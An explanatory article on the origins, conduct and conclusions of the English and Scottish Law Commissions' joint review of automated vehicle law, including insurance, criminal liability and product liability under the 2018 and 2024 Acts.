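# The Scottish Law Commission and the origins of the joint review of automated vehicle law

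## How the review was commissioned and what it was asked to do

In March 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission began a joint review of the law on self-driving vehicles. Both are independent public bodies, which the UK Parliament set up through the Law Commissions Act 1965 to recommend law reforms in their own jurisdictions. ("The Law Commission" on its own means the one for England and Wales.) They research a subject, consult the public and report to ministers, who decide whether to put a bill before a parliament. The two Commissions published their final report in January 2022, and the UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act two years later.

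The review was requested by the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), which the UK government had created in July 2015 as a joint unit of its transport and business departments. CCAV develops policy on self-driving vehicles and also funds work on them. According to the review's first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), CCAV was putting £250 million into research and development projects, and industry was matching the sum.

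For the purposes of the review, an automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, meaning that for at least part of a journey no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. This excludes driver aids such as cruise control. The terms of reference, the agreed written statement of what a review must, may and may not consider, also require Level 4 or above on the scale of SAE International, an engineering society. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a human could). According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of *Automated Vehicles*, a Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, for example on motorways, and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. At Level 3 the human need not watch the road either, but must take over when the system requests it. The wording about monitoring could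 therefore arguably include Level 3, which only the Level 4 requirement excludes. When the Law Commissions restated the definition at the start of their paper, they left out the SAE level and took their wording from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act), which deals with insurance for such vehicles.

### From the Industrial Strategy to the start of work

The Law Commission takes on projects by two main routes. Every few years it draws up a programme, which the Lord Chancellor (the UK justice minister) has to approve, and it also accepts one-off references from ministers. Automated vehicles came in through a programme, though public demand played little visible part. When the Commission opened its consultation on the programme in July 2016, it suggested thirteen possible subjects, including surrogacy, leasehold and weddings, but not automated vehicles. The Law Commission's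 *Thirteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2017) records 1,315 submissions on 222 topics, 343 of them on surrogacy. Its entry for automated vehicles opens with CCAV's request.

The Law Commission chooses projects by importance, suitability and available resources. Under its agreement with the Lord Chancellor, the responsible department must also show a serious intention to take reform forward, so a request from that department helps the case for a project. For automated vehicles, the responsible departments were Transport and Business, which jointly ran CCAV.

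The commissioners settled the text of the programme on 8 November 2017, so CCAV had presumably made its request by then. In the same month the government launched its Industrial Strategy, which set four "grand challenges". One was to make the UK a world leader in the future of mobility, with automated vehicles as a key part. The news release for the first consultation, the Scottish Law Commission's *Law Commissions’ Open Consultation into New Rules for UK’s Self-Driving Future* (2018), presents the review as part of that challenge. The dates suggest a looser connection, in which the review and the strategy grew out of the same policy at about the same time and the strategy provided a framework the review could fit into.

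The Lord Chancellor, David Lidington, approved the programme on 14 December 2017. It contained fourteen projects, according to the Law Commission's next annual report. The automated vehicles project was expected to start in February 2018, while others, such as the one on burial and cremation law, had to wait for resources. The start slipped by a month, and on 6 March 2018 the Scottish Law Commission announced the launch in a two-sentence notice, *Joint Project on Automated Vehicles* (2018).

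The assignment was unusual because law reformers usually fix problems in old law, and nobody had previously asked either Commission to adapt the law to circumstances that mostly did not yet exist. The Law Commissions thought that regulating too early could stifle innovation and regulating too late could endanger people.

### The terms of reference

The Department for Transport supplied the terms of reference, and the Law Commissions printed them in full at the back of their first paper. The terms are undated, but the Department calls the 2018 Act a bill in them, so most of the text must have been written before the Act passed. One footnote cites a June 2018 edition of the SAE standard and looks like a later addition.

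Under the opening clauses, the Law Commission was to deliver by 2021 a "modern and robust package of reforms promoting automated vehicles" that would also bring the vehicles into public transport and on-demand passenger services. The Department then listed the relevant law: product liability, seller's liability, negligence, criminal sanctions, insurance, road traffic legislation and the Highway Code. CCAV had already begun reforms for testing and early deployment, and the Law Commission was to work out the long-term changes that "full-scale deployment" would need.

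Within that field the Department wanted to know where the law had gaps or uncertainties, and it put five questions in particular:

1. Who is the "driver", or the responsible person, when a vehicle drives itself?
2. How should the law divide civil and criminal responsibility when a human and a machine share control?
3. What part should automated vehicles play in public transport, car sharing and newer services that sell journeys on demand?
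4. Does the law need new criminal offences for interference with the vehicles and other novel conduct?
5. How will the vehicles affect other road users, and what can protect those people from risk?

The list was open ("including but not limited to"), and the Law Commissions repeated it in their first chapter with only small changes of wording. The first question was the most productive. Their provisional answer was a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is fit and qualified to drive but is not the driver while the vehicle drives itself.

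In a separate clause on models of accountability for artificial intelligence, the Department wrote "may" rather than the "will" it used elsewhere. The Law Commission could look at causation and at the legal test for the standard of care, which in ordinary negligence is what a reasonably careful driver would have done and has no obvious equivalent for software. It could compare fault-based liability with strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless, and consider regulation by licence. The Department also asked whether the Commission's 2014 proposals on taxis and private hire, which assumed a human driver separate from the vehicle, could be extended to automated vehicles.

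On ethics, the Law Commission was to "highlight the regulatory choices", for instance in how developers program their software, but to avoid judging which ethical outcomes are desirable. It could suggest approaches that would promote consistency and transparency. In the first consultation paper, the Law Commissions accordingly asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, break the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians, but gave no answer of their own. They also asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they put on human lives. The instructions allowed this question because it concerned transparency.

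The Department placed three subjects "predominantly outside scope" because other people were working on them: data protection and privacy, theft and cyber security, and land use policy. It also ruled out the effect of automation on workforce planning. The review still had to consider some cyber security, because the fourth question, on interference, raised the issue of hacking. The Law Commissions therefore reviewed the existing computer misuse offences and provisionally concluded that these already cover someone who hacks into an automated vehicle.

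The Law Commissions wrote that they had not been asked to consider freight or taxation, but the Department's terms mention neither. The terms refer throughout to the "travelling public" and passenger services, so it is fair to infer that they exclude freight. The Law Commissions also gave their own reasons for excluding it, noting that freight has a distinct regulatory framework and specialised stakeholders.

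Under the remaining clauses, the Law Commission was to draw comparisons with foreign law and with shipping and aviation, where automation is already common. It was also to bear in mind, but not focus on, the international road traffic conventions, roadworthiness, driver licensing, enforcement and CCAV's code of practice for testing.

### How Scotland came in and Northern Ireland did not

The Department addressed all of this to "the Law Commission", in the singular, and described the task as a review of the regulatory framework "for England and Wales". Scotland first appears in the last clause. The review would also cover the frameworks of Scotland and Northern Ireland "subject to agreement", and the Department intended it to be a joint project with the Scottish Law Commission "if practicable".

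The Law Commission's role does not cover Scots law, so the Department could not have extended the English review to Scotland. In its December 2017 programme, the Law Commission undertook only to discuss with the Scottish Law Commission how best to reflect the position in Scotland in cases where Parliament might extend a reform there.

The Scottish Law Commission had evidently agreed by 30 January 2018, when it submitted its *Tenth Programme of Law Reform* (2018) to the Scottish Ministers with a statement that CCAV had asked both Commissions to do the work. The Law Society of Scotland's *Commissions begin project on law around driverless vehicles* (2018), a report from the day of the launch, says instead that CCAV asked the English body and that the Scottish one "will join". Both accounts can be true if CCAV asked the English body first and the Scottish body later. The Scottish Law Commission's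 project page, *Automated vehicles*, dates CCAV's commission to 2018, which is too late for the English request but would fit a separate Scottish one.

Neither the Tenth Programme nor the annual reports give a date for the agreement. The Scottish Law Commission's *Annual Report 2017* (2018), which the commissioners signed two days after the programme, does not mention automated vehicles. They wrote only that they expected to begin joint projects "referred to us by UK Ministers".

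That phrase is the best clue to the legal route. The Tenth Programme has seven numbered projects. Surrogacy, the other new joint project, is item 6, but automated vehicles is not on the list. It appears in the introduction, under joint work with the Law Commission. The commissioners wrote that, for any topic outside the programme, they would either ask the Scottish Ministers to modify the programme or have ministers refer the topic to them under section 3(1)(e) of the 1965 Act. The Scottish Law Commission's *Spring 2018 e-bulletin* (2018) also describes the project as work "in addition" to the programme.

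The foreword to the Scottish Law Commission's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) suggests otherwise, as the chairman, Lord Pentland, counted self-driving vehicles among the subjects of the Tenth Programme. The foreword is probably imprecise, because the body of the report treats the project as separate from the programme's seven items, as does the Scottish Law Commission's *Annual Report 2019* (2020). Most likely, the joint review had a different statutory basis at each commission. UK ministers would have referred it to the Scottish Law Commission under section 3(1)(e), while the Law Commission of England and Wales undertook it as a programme item with the Lord Chancellor's approval. This is an inference, because the Scottish commissioners named the department that had made the surrogacy reference but wrote only that CCAV had requested the automated vehicles review.

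The Department had hoped to include Northern Ireland, and there was a precedent, since all three UK law commissions had worked together on electoral law. But the Northern Ireland Law Commission was by then "operating at reduced capacity", as the Law Commission put it, and neither of the other two can make recommendations for Northern Ireland. The law was different too, since the main road traffic statutes and the insurance part of the 2018 Act do not apply there, and Northern Ireland's own institutions are responsible for road vehicles. In the first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wrote that their remit did not extend to Northern Ireland, but they acknowledged that the issues arise across the UK and invited comments from people there. They did not record whether anyone had sought or refused the agreement that the terms required.

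### Whether the review was neutral

Two phrases in the terms are hard to reconcile with a neutral inquiry. The Department wanted reforms "promoting" automated vehicles, and it wrote that "CCAV's aims will inform the Law Commission's review". In the same clause, the Department cited the Law Commission's independence as a reason for choosing it.

Near the start of the first paper, the Law Commissions wrote that they work closely with government departments but independently, under terms agreed in advance. They added that nobody had asked them to decide whether vehicle automation is a desirable policy. That restriction is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a reviewer can be free to reach its own answers while someone else sets the question. This review could not conclude that automation was undesirable, because it could not consider the matter. There is a decent reason for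 the restriction, though. Both Commissions choose projects partly on whether they are suitable for a non-political body, and the Scottish Law Commission turns down topics that are more political than legal. They could hardly have taken on this subject if it had included the political question.

The commissions' public language was less careful, and suggested that they thought automation desirable. In its Tenth Programme the Scottish Law Commission wrote that the review would "directly support" the UK government's aims and help to secure a "vibrant, world-leading" industry. PoliticsHome's *14 new areas of law set for reform* reported that Sir David Bean, chair of the Law Commission, promised law that "supports cutting edge technical innovation". At the launch of the first consultation, the English commissioner Nicholas Paines hoped for an environment in which the technology could "flourish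 whilst maintaining public safety", and his Scottish colleague Caroline Drummond hoped for a framework that "allows this industry to flourish".

Cycling Scotland, the national cycling organisation, commented on the same tone in *Automated Vehicles* (2019), its response to the consultation. The summary of the first paper gives three objectives: safety, clear liability, and the removal of "unnecessary blocks" that might delay the benefits of automation. Cycling Scotland argued that these objectives conflict, and that the third "assumes that there are only benefits". As an example of a drawback, it said that a larger number of cars would use road space less efficiently than public transport does. It also thought the exercise somewhat premature, because vehicles that could drive themselves safely everywhere were "a distant technological dream".

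Cycling Scotland was right about the wording. The full paper's version of the third objective, "to reap the benefits of driving automation", is milder but has the same slant. The criticism goes too far as a description of the whole paper, since the Law Commissions ranked safety first and wrote at length about how automation can fail. But they passed over the kind of drawback in Cycling Scotland's example, which arises even if every vehicle drives perfectly. The terms of reference made that easy to do, because land use policy was mostly out of scope. The Law Commissions had also put off public transport to a second paper.

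Despite the friendly language, the Law Commissions provisionally proposed to ban automated driving systems that lacked official authorisation. They also proposed to make a named company responsible for the safety of each system, with fines or loss of approval as possible penalties. Cycling Scotland supported the ban but opposed making a company responsible, because it wanted responsibility to stay with the person in the vehicle.

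## How two commissions ran one project

In public, the two Law Commissions worked almost as a single body. On 8 November 2018 they published a single paper, number 240 in the Law Commission's series of consultation papers and number 166 in the Scottish Law Commission's series of discussion papers, with the same 46 questions for readers on both sides of the border. Where the law differed, they covered each system in turn. Their chapter on interference with vehicles, for example, has separate passages on England and Wales and on Scotland for most of the offences, followed by shared questions.

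Consultees sent their responses to the Law Commission in London, through an online form or by email or post to its automated vehicles team. Malcolm McMillan, the Scottish Law Commission's chief executive, explained this to Scottish consultees in a covering letter, *Joint Consultation Paper on Automated Vehicles* (2018). He wrote that the Law Commission was "co-ordinating the submission of responses", so they should send their comments there. The Law Commission could then share the responses with the Scottish Law Commission and with government. The two commissions published joint analyses of the responses, and the Law Commission put the responses themselves on its website.

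### Commissioners and staff

Each body put one of its commissioners in charge, and London had more continuity than Edinburgh. Nicholas Paines, the commissioner for public law and Welsh law, led in London and was still speaking for the project when the final report came out. Caroline Drummond led in Edinburgh at first, but David Bartos had taken over by the end. The Scottish project manager also changed, from Charles Garland to Alastair Smith. Jessica Uguccioni, one of the London lawyers on the first paper, was still the contact for enquiries on the impact assessment that accompanied the final report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *AVs* (2022).

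In the first paper the Law Commissions credited twelve members of staff:

| | London | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 team manager | 1 project manager |
| Lawyers credited as such | 2 | 0 |
| Research assistants | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 |

London seems to have done most of the work, and the handling of responses also suggests this. But Edinburgh may well have committed as large a share of its people, since three to one is also roughly the ratio between the two organisations' staff. The Ministry of Justice's *Tailored Review of the Law Commission of England and Wales*, published in early 2019, put the Law Commission's staff at the equivalent of 57.4 full-time employees. At the end of 2018 the Scottish Law Commission listed 17 people, six of them part-time, besides its five commissioners.

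Those people also had other work. Drummond, Garland (who was part-time) and the legal assistant Alison Hetherington were the whole team on the commercial leases project too, for which they published a discussion paper in May 2018 and then held twenty seminars. Paines was also busy, with five projects in his section of the Law Commission's annual report for 2018-19.

The credits don't show how many hours each person worked, who drafted which chapter, or who made the final decisions on policy. They cover everyone who contributed "at various stages", so the six London research assistants may not all have worked on the paper at the same time. No one in Edinburgh is listed as a lawyer, partly because the Scottish Law Commission's solicitors have the title of project manager.

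### Who paid

The Scottish Government funds the Scottish Law Commission, whose running costs were £1.47 million in 2018. The only other money mentioned in the Commission's report for that year came from Historic Environment Scotland, which paid to use part of its offices. It seems that the Scottish Government paid for the Commission's share of the project in the first year, although a unit of the UK government had requested the work. The published figures cover spending rather than income, so they do not rule out a contribution from the UK government.

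The Law Commission cost £4.80 million in the year to March 2019, according to its *Annual Report 2018-19* (2019). Its core funding, which comes from the UK Parliament through the Ministry of Justice, was only £2.21 million, down from £2.9 million four years earlier. To fill the gap, it charged government departments for projects. The Department for Transport paid for the automated vehicles project. The Law Commission's news release on the final report, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, quotes the transport minister Trudy Harrison as saying that "the Department funded this independent report". She did not say how much it paid or whether any of the money went to the Scottish Law Commission.

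The Ministry of Justice had meant these charges to save money and to steer the Law Commission towards reforms that departments would carry out. But a Law Commission witness told a House of Commons committee that the search for project money had given the impression that fundraising, rather than the needs of law reform, was driving the work. The witness called this impression "not entirely accurate", but added that the Law Commission had been unable to start some projects in its thirteenth programme because they depended on core funds.

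The project's funding probably helps to explain why work on automated vehicles started within three months of the programme's approval while other subjects waited. The Law Commission needed the income at the time. A general election had delayed the programme by six months, and as a result the Ministry of Justice had to cover a £387,000 overspend in 2017-18. The Law Commission therefore had a financial reason to accept the project as well as legal ones, though this does not show that the money affected the conclusions.

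In September 2020, two and a half years into the automated vehicles project, the Law Commission agreed a new funding model with the Lord Chancellor, Robert Buckland (Law Commission, 2020). He later described it to the House of Commons as "a return to a full funding model" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He wanted projects to be chosen according to the need for reform rather than the availability of money.

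### CCAV's part once work had begun

The Law Commissions agreed with CCAV to hold a review point in March 2019, shortly after the first consultation was due to close. They had left the rest of the programme open so that the responses could influence what they covered and when, and they hoped to publish a timetable in April. The timetable was public by 19 June 2019, when they summarised the first round of responses. They planned a second paper later that year, a third in 2020 and a final report in 2021. How far CCAV shaped this plan is unclear.

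Later the Law Commissions and CCAV shared evidence and divided up the technical work. Consultants or officials (the Scottish Law Commission's project page does not specify which) prepared an economic analysis for them jointly. In July 2021 the Commissions wrote that they were still working "collaboratively" with CCAV. Many of their proposals depended on specifications that others would write, such as which driving scenarios to test vehicles in, how to measure bad driving and what data a vehicle must record. They noted that the government was working on these in its safety and security programme, CAVPASS, and undertook to take the results into account.

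### Why they consulted in rounds

A Law Commission project normally has one main consultation, after which the team refines its policy and reports. For automated vehicles, the Law Commissions planned a series of consultations from the start to address the risk of regulating too early or too late. This would let them test ideas and respond to developments in a technology that Sir Nicholas Green, who chaired the Law Commission from August 2018, called "not yet fully formed".

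The Scottish Law Commission had also published several papers for its recently finished review of contract law, but each of those five discussion papers covered a different topic. In the automated vehicles review, the commissions used the third paper to revisit proposals from the first.

The user-in-charge role shows how this worked. When the Law Commissions proposed it in 2018, 79% of those who answered the question agreed, but many asked how it would apply to someone supervising a vehicle remotely. In response, the third consultation paper proposed that a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle or in direct sight of it. This caused "considerable confusion and concern". Respondents pointed out that nobody was developing a vehicle that needed a user-in-charge standing outside it, and in July 2021 the Law Commissions agreed to reconsider. Their final report described the user-in-charge as the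 human in the driving seat. Had they consulted only once, they might have recommended including people outside the vehicle but in direct sight of it.

Consulting in rounds also let the commissions postpone some decisions and hurry others. In June 2019 they thought it "premature" to decide whether people using Level 3 systems should be exempt from the laws on distracted driving, because nobody yet knew how those systems would operate. In the same document they urged the government to take "immediate steps" towards a safety assurance scheme, including deciding who would run it and how to test vehicles, so that work could begin before the final report.

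Each consultation round took months to write, run and analyse, which is a drawback if acting too late is one of the dangers.

### The timetable and the final report

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission held more than sixty meetings before they published anything, and more than 350 over the whole project. They reported 404 written responses to their three consultations, with 178 to the first and 117 to the third, which leaves 109 for the second.

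| Published | Closed | Subject | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2018 | 8 or 18 February 2019 | Safety assurance and legal liability | 178 |
| 16 October 2019 | 3 February 2020 | Passenger services and public transport | 109 |
| 18 December 2020 | 18 March 2021 | The legislation needed, in detail | 117 |

The sources differ on the first closing date. The paper and McMillan's letter give 8 February, while the Scottish project page gives 18 February. The later date also appears in the Scottish Law Commission's annual report for 2018, so it is unlikely to be a slip on the web page. The commissioners signed that report on 12 February 2019, four days after the earlier date. The most likely explanation is a ten-day extension.

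Hetherington (2019), in *Automated driving*, put the responses to the first round at 2,000 pages. The Law Commissions' analysis of them ran to 190 pages. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled more than 2,000 of its members for that round. Private individuals sent 17% of the responses to the first paper (about 30 people), 3% to the second (about three) and 8% to the third (about nine). The share from manufacturers, developers and fleet operators rose from 15% to 20%, which the Law Commissions attributed to the technical nature of the third paper. Fewer members of the public therefore commented as the proposals became more definite, though safety, road user and disability groups still responded.

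The final report was due in March 2021 and came out on 26 January 2022, ten months late. The schedule had started to slip by October 2019, when the second paper appeared four months after the Scottish Law Commission had expected it. The third paper came out in the last two weeks of 2020, and its consultation closed in March 2021, which made the original date for the report impossible. In July 2021 the Law Commissions promised the report by the end of the year without explaining the delay, though they thanked respondents for taking part despite "the added pressures of COVID-19". The pandemic may also have slowed the Law Commissions, but they did not say so.

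Like the first paper, the report was a single text with two numbers, 404 for the Law Commission and 258 for the Scottish Law Commission. It went before the UK Parliament as House of Commons paper 1068 and before the Scottish Parliament as SG/2022/15. The Scottish Law Commission submits most of its reports to the Scottish Ministers, but it reports to UK ministers where a subject involves law reserved to the UK Parliament. This report involved both devolved and reserved law. It was then for the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments to decide whether to accept the recommendations and legislate.

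## What the review built on the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

The 2018 Act was still a bill when the review began. On 13 March 2018, a week after the launch, a minister wrote to explain whether it would cover Level 3 systems. It had become law by the time the first consultation paper came out in November. The Law Commissions left its insurance scheme almost unchanged, but they applied its definition of a vehicle "driving itself" well beyond insurance.

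### How the insurance scheme works

Since 1930, people who use motor vehicles on British roads have had to insure against the harm they may do to others. That insurance covers the driver's liability, which normally depends on the driver having been careless. If a car is driving itself, there may be no careless driver, and an injured person might have to sue the manufacturer. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission heard that drivers' insurers usually pay even where a defect may have caused the crash, mainly because it is hard to tell a defect from bad driving. The Commissions doubted that insurers would keep paying once there was no driver to share the blame.

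Part 1 of the 2018 Act avoids the problem by making the insurer itself liable. As Parliament passed it, it works in four steps:

1. Under section 1, the Secretary of State for Transport keeps a list of vehicles that, in the minister's opinion, can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so on roads in Great Britain.
2. Under section 2, if a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage. The victim does not have to show that anybody was at fault.
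3. Under section 3, the insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame.
4. Under section 5, once the insurer has settled with the victim, it has two years to claim the money back from anyone else who was liable for the accident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a listed car is driving itself through a town when it hits a pedestrian who stepped out while looking at her phone. Her injuries are worth £100,000, and a court would hold her 20% responsible, so the insurer pays her £80,000. The woman in the driving seat hurt her neck and claims £10,000. Compulsory motor insurance would not normally cover a driver's own injuries, but under the 2018 Act the insurer pays her too. It does not have to pay for the £15,000 of damage to the car. If a faulty sensor caused the accident, the insurer can try to recover its £90,000 from the manufacturer.

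The result changes if the car crashed because its owner, the woman in the driving seat, had ignored a software update she knew was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay the pedestrian her £80,000, but it can recover that sum from the owner. The policy may also exclude the owner's own £10,000.

The scheme had a gap from the start, because the insurer is liable only if the vehicle is insured. When an ordinary driver is uninsured, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, pays the victim's claim against that driver. If an uninsured car was driving itself, there might be no such claim for the Bureau to pay. In 2018 the government was negotiating with the Bureau to close the gap.

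### From insurance to criminal law

The review borrowed a definition from the 2018 Act that tests whether anyone needs to control or monitor the vehicle. The definition at first mattered only for compensation, but the Law Commissions provisionally proposed also using it to determine who is the driver in criminal law.

Criminal law needed such a line because the courts interpret "driving" flexibly. English judges have said that driving essentially means using the controls to direct the vehicle's movement. Yet in *Burgoyne v Phillips* (1983) they held that a drunk man was driving when his car rolled 30 feet with the steering locked and no key in the ignition. A court might also decide that someone reading a book in an automated car was driving when the car drove itself through a red light.

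The Law Commissions considered two arguments for leaving the user liable. The threat of prosecution might put people off vehicles with poor safety records, and users could pass any fines on to the company responsible. They rejected both because a criminal penalty expresses public censure as well as imposing a cost. According to the Commissions' 2019 analysis, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that the user should not count as the driver.

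When a car drove itself, someone might still have to take over when the system reached its limits, and someone had to be responsible for how the car drove. The Law Commissions gave the first role to the user-in-charge, who would commit an offence by being drunk, disqualified or unlicensed, and who would also be responsible for insurance and roadworthiness. The company that put the system forward for authorisation would be responsible for the driving. This idea came from Australia's National Transport Commission, which had argued that ordinary traffic penalties are designed to influence human drivers and that the low fines would do little to make a company improve its system.

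The Law Commissions illustrated the proposal with a car that a speed camera records at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. Police guidance allows a tolerance of 10% plus 2 mph, which makes the threshold 35 mph here. At present the police send a notice to the car's registered keeper, who must say who was driving. Under the proposal, the keeper would reply that the car was driving itself and give the police the data. The police would then look for the cause. If the highway authority had put up unclear signs, it could replace them. If the person responsible for the car had failed to update the software, that person could face prosecution. If the software itself seemed to be at fault, the police would pass the case to a regulator, which could order the company to improve the system, fine it, or suspend or withdraw approval.

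In the consultation, 89% of respondents agreed that a regulator should have such powers over the company. Many disliked the keeper's part in the process, since a keeper might not know whether the system had been on and might not own the data. They wanted the police to get the data directly. Others thought regulators should respond to patterns of incidents rather than single lapses. The charity Cycling UK insisted that the threat of suspension had to be real, despite the inconvenience a suspension might cause.

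The final report kept the main parts of this structure. In it, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission said that the 2018 definition had been widely accepted and that they agreed with it. They now called the company the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity". They also recommended that some vehicles could run without a user-in-charge. The occupants would then be passengers, and a licensed operator would oversee the journey.

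But by 2022 the 2018 Act's definition covered more vehicles. When the bill was before Parliament, the government had indicated that it would list only vehicles that could bring themselves to a safe stop, which the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission took to mean Level 4 or above. Their final report did not rely on SAE levels. A vehicle could count as self-driving even if the human sometimes had to take over, provided that the vehicle gave a clear signal and enough time. If the human failed to respond, a controlled stop in the lane might be enough. Whether such a vehicle met the definition therefore depended largely on what it means to "monitor" a vehicle. The Law Commissions concluded that someone who can look away from the road, but must respond to an alarm, is not monitoring the vehicle.

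The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of responses to the third consultation, records that 50 of the 84 people and organisations who answered the question agreed with the change and six disagreed outright. A significant minority objected to approving any system that could not stop safely after its user ignored the alarm. Twenty-eight raised concerns about how much time the user would need. The Law Commissions had suggested at least 10 seconds.

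### Three doubts about the 2018 Act

In the first consultation, the Law Commissions asked only whether three parts of the insurance scheme needed clarifying. They did not set out to reconsider the principles of the scheme.

Contributory negligence is the rule that reduces a victim's compensation for their own carelessness. The Act's provisions on it are awkward because the ordinary rule compares the fault of two parties, and the insurer has done nothing wrong. The Act therefore requires a court to imagine that the victim is suing someone other than the insurer, and then that the vehicle's behaviour was the insurer's fault. The Law Commissions worried that courts would picture a human driver. They gave the example of a cyclist riding at night without lights. A human driver would have trouble seeing the cyclist, who would therefore bear much of the blame for a collision. But a car with lidar,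 which senses objects with lasers, might detect an unlit cyclist as well as a lit one.

Of the 79 respondents who addressed the point, 29 thought the provisions clear enough, 31 did not and 19 gave some other answer. Most insurers were content with the provisions because they thought the intention was clear, even if the wording was not. The law firm Allen & Overy suggested that courts could solve the lidar problem by comparing the car with a competent driver who had the same information. The Senators of the College of Justice, Scotland's senior judges, would have preferred a new provision written for the purpose.

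Causation produced a sharper dispute. An insurer is liable only if the vehicle "caused" the accident, at least in part, and Parliament left the courts to decide what that word means. Suppose an automated car correctly swerves to avoid an erratic cyclist and damages a parked car. If the automated car's insurer has to pay the parked car's owner and the cyclist has no money, the insurer cannot recover the loss. The Law Commissions expected courts to care more about compensating the victim than about fault, but would not predict the outcome.

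According to the Law Commissions, 39 of 80 respondents wanted guidance on causation, 33 would have left it to the courts and eight had no firm view. Twelve of the 13 insurers who answered wanted guidance, mostly so that they could price the risk. But those who wanted guidance disagreed about what it should say. Direct Line, an insurer, had understood that the usual rules on fault would apply and wanted this confirmed. Stewarts Law, a law firm, wanted confirmation that fault was irrelevant, so that insurers could not refuse to pay because an accident was unavoidable. Guidance would therefore have settled whether insurers had to pay regardless of fault. That is a question of policy, so the Law Commissions had reason to be wary of presenting the guidance as a clarification.

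The third doubt was about data. An automated car can generate several terabytes a day during testing, too much to keep, yet an injured person normally has three years to claim. The Association of British Insurers had proposed saving a short list of data for at least six months, covering at least 30 seconds before an incident and 15 seconds after it. This would not work if the car did not detect the incident, for example because a cyclist fell while swerving to avoid it. By the time the cyclist claimed, the insurer might be unable to check whether the car had been there.

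The Law Commissions asked whether victims should have to report an accident within a set period, so that someone could save the data. Insurers liked the idea as protection against fraud, and several respondents suggested a limit of 24 hours. Lawyers for injured people objected strongly. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers pointed out that a victim might be incapacitated, or might think an injury minor and later learn that it was life-changing. FiveAI, a developer, suggested a compromise in which victims would have a "soft" duty to report but would not lose their claims if they failed to report.

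In 2019 the Law Commissions decided that the 2018 Act might be "good enough for now" and should be reviewed after practical experience. They refused to shorten the time for claims. Instead, the companies that design the systems would have to show that a vehicle could recognise collisions and store the relevant data before it could be approved. This seems right, since an injured pedestrian has no control over what a car records. In the third consultation they asked about a duty to give data to insurers and about storing some of it for three years.

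The 2022 report kept the scheme and left the rules on contributory negligence and causation unchanged. Its recommendations on civil liability dealt with data retention and sharing, uninsured vehicles and insurers' claims against manufacturers.

### Product liability and Nicholas Bevan's criticism

An insurer trying to recover its payout from a manufacturer will usually rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes a producer liable, without proof of carelessness, for harm done by a product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But the producer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a promising defence for makers of new technology. The Act also does not cover damage to commercial property, so an insurer that had paid for a damaged shop front would have to prove negligence. It is uncertain whether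 "product" includes software sent to a car after it is sold. English courts have treated a program on a disk as goods, but not the program by itself.

Despite these problems, the Law Commissions did not make a general review of product liability a priority. They expected insurers to compensate victims, and any later claim against a manufacturer to be a commercial matter between two well-resourced companies. Regulators would set safety standards, and courts were unlikely to impose stricter ones. The criminal law would deal with blame, because damages for a death can be too low to hold a large company to account. In England and Wales at the time, the fixed award for bereavement was £12,980.

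The argument about standards is the weakest. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip replacement, the judge held that official approval can be powerful evidence that a product is safe enough. The Law Commissions saw a paradox in this, because the more permissive the regulator is, the harder it becomes to win a claim against the manufacturer. Product liability would therefore offer the least protection where the regulator had been too lenient.

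The Law Commissions singled out software for a possible review, and 53 of the 87 respondents on that question supported one. Many added that it should cover software in every kind of product, since special rules for cars would put one industry at a disadvantage. The Law Commissions accepted this and left the matter to the government. That was a sensible division of labour, but it postponed an answer to a harder problem raised by the Faculty of Advocates, the body for Scottish advocates. Even if software counts as a product, a claimant must show that a defect in it caused the accident, and it may be impossible to work out why a neural network acted as it did. The Faculty suggested that courts should presume that the automated system caused any accident that happened under its control.

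The legal consultant Nicholas Bevan made the more basic objection that the insurance scheme covers only vehicles that can drive themselves, in *Answer to Consultation Question 40* (2019), a web page that also contains his answers on civil liability. The scheme does not help victims of driver assistance and Level 3 systems, which he considered arguably more dangerous and which were already on the road or soon would be. If the human driver was not at fault, these victims may have to bring a technical and expensive claim against a multinational company, which will often not be worth the cost for modest injuries. He wanted the government either to reform the 1987 Act or to extend the insurance scheme to these vehicles.

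Bevan also found faults in the scheme itself. It sets no standard for judging an automated system's driving, which could be compared with that of a careful human, competent software or a perfect driver. It also leaves unclear whether an insurer can escape liability by having a policy cancelled retrospectively because the customer obtained it by fraud. Bevan thought Parliament should settle such questions in advance, because otherwise an injured person would have to pay for the appeal that settled them.

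Bevan's main objection is a good one, and several groups of claimants' lawyers shared it. The gap is narrower in practice than in law because drivers' insurers tend to pay without arguing over whether the car or the driver was to blame, but victims have no right to insist on this. The Law Commissions recorded the objection without proposing to extend the scheme. Their later decision to count some vehicles that ask for human help as self-driving would bring part of the group Bevan said was missing into the scheme, but driver assistance would remain outside it.

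### From a list to an authorisation

The 2024 Act keeps the insurance scheme but abolishes the list of vehicles it applied to. The scheme now covers vehicles that the Secretary of State has authorised as self-driving. The list let manufacturers, owners and insurers know which vehicles were covered, but it placed no continuing duty on anyone to keep those vehicles safe. Authorisation requires a company to answer for how the vehicle drives, and it also determines whether the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the driving. The 2018 definition was the starting point for these rules, which now determine the scope of the insurance scheme.

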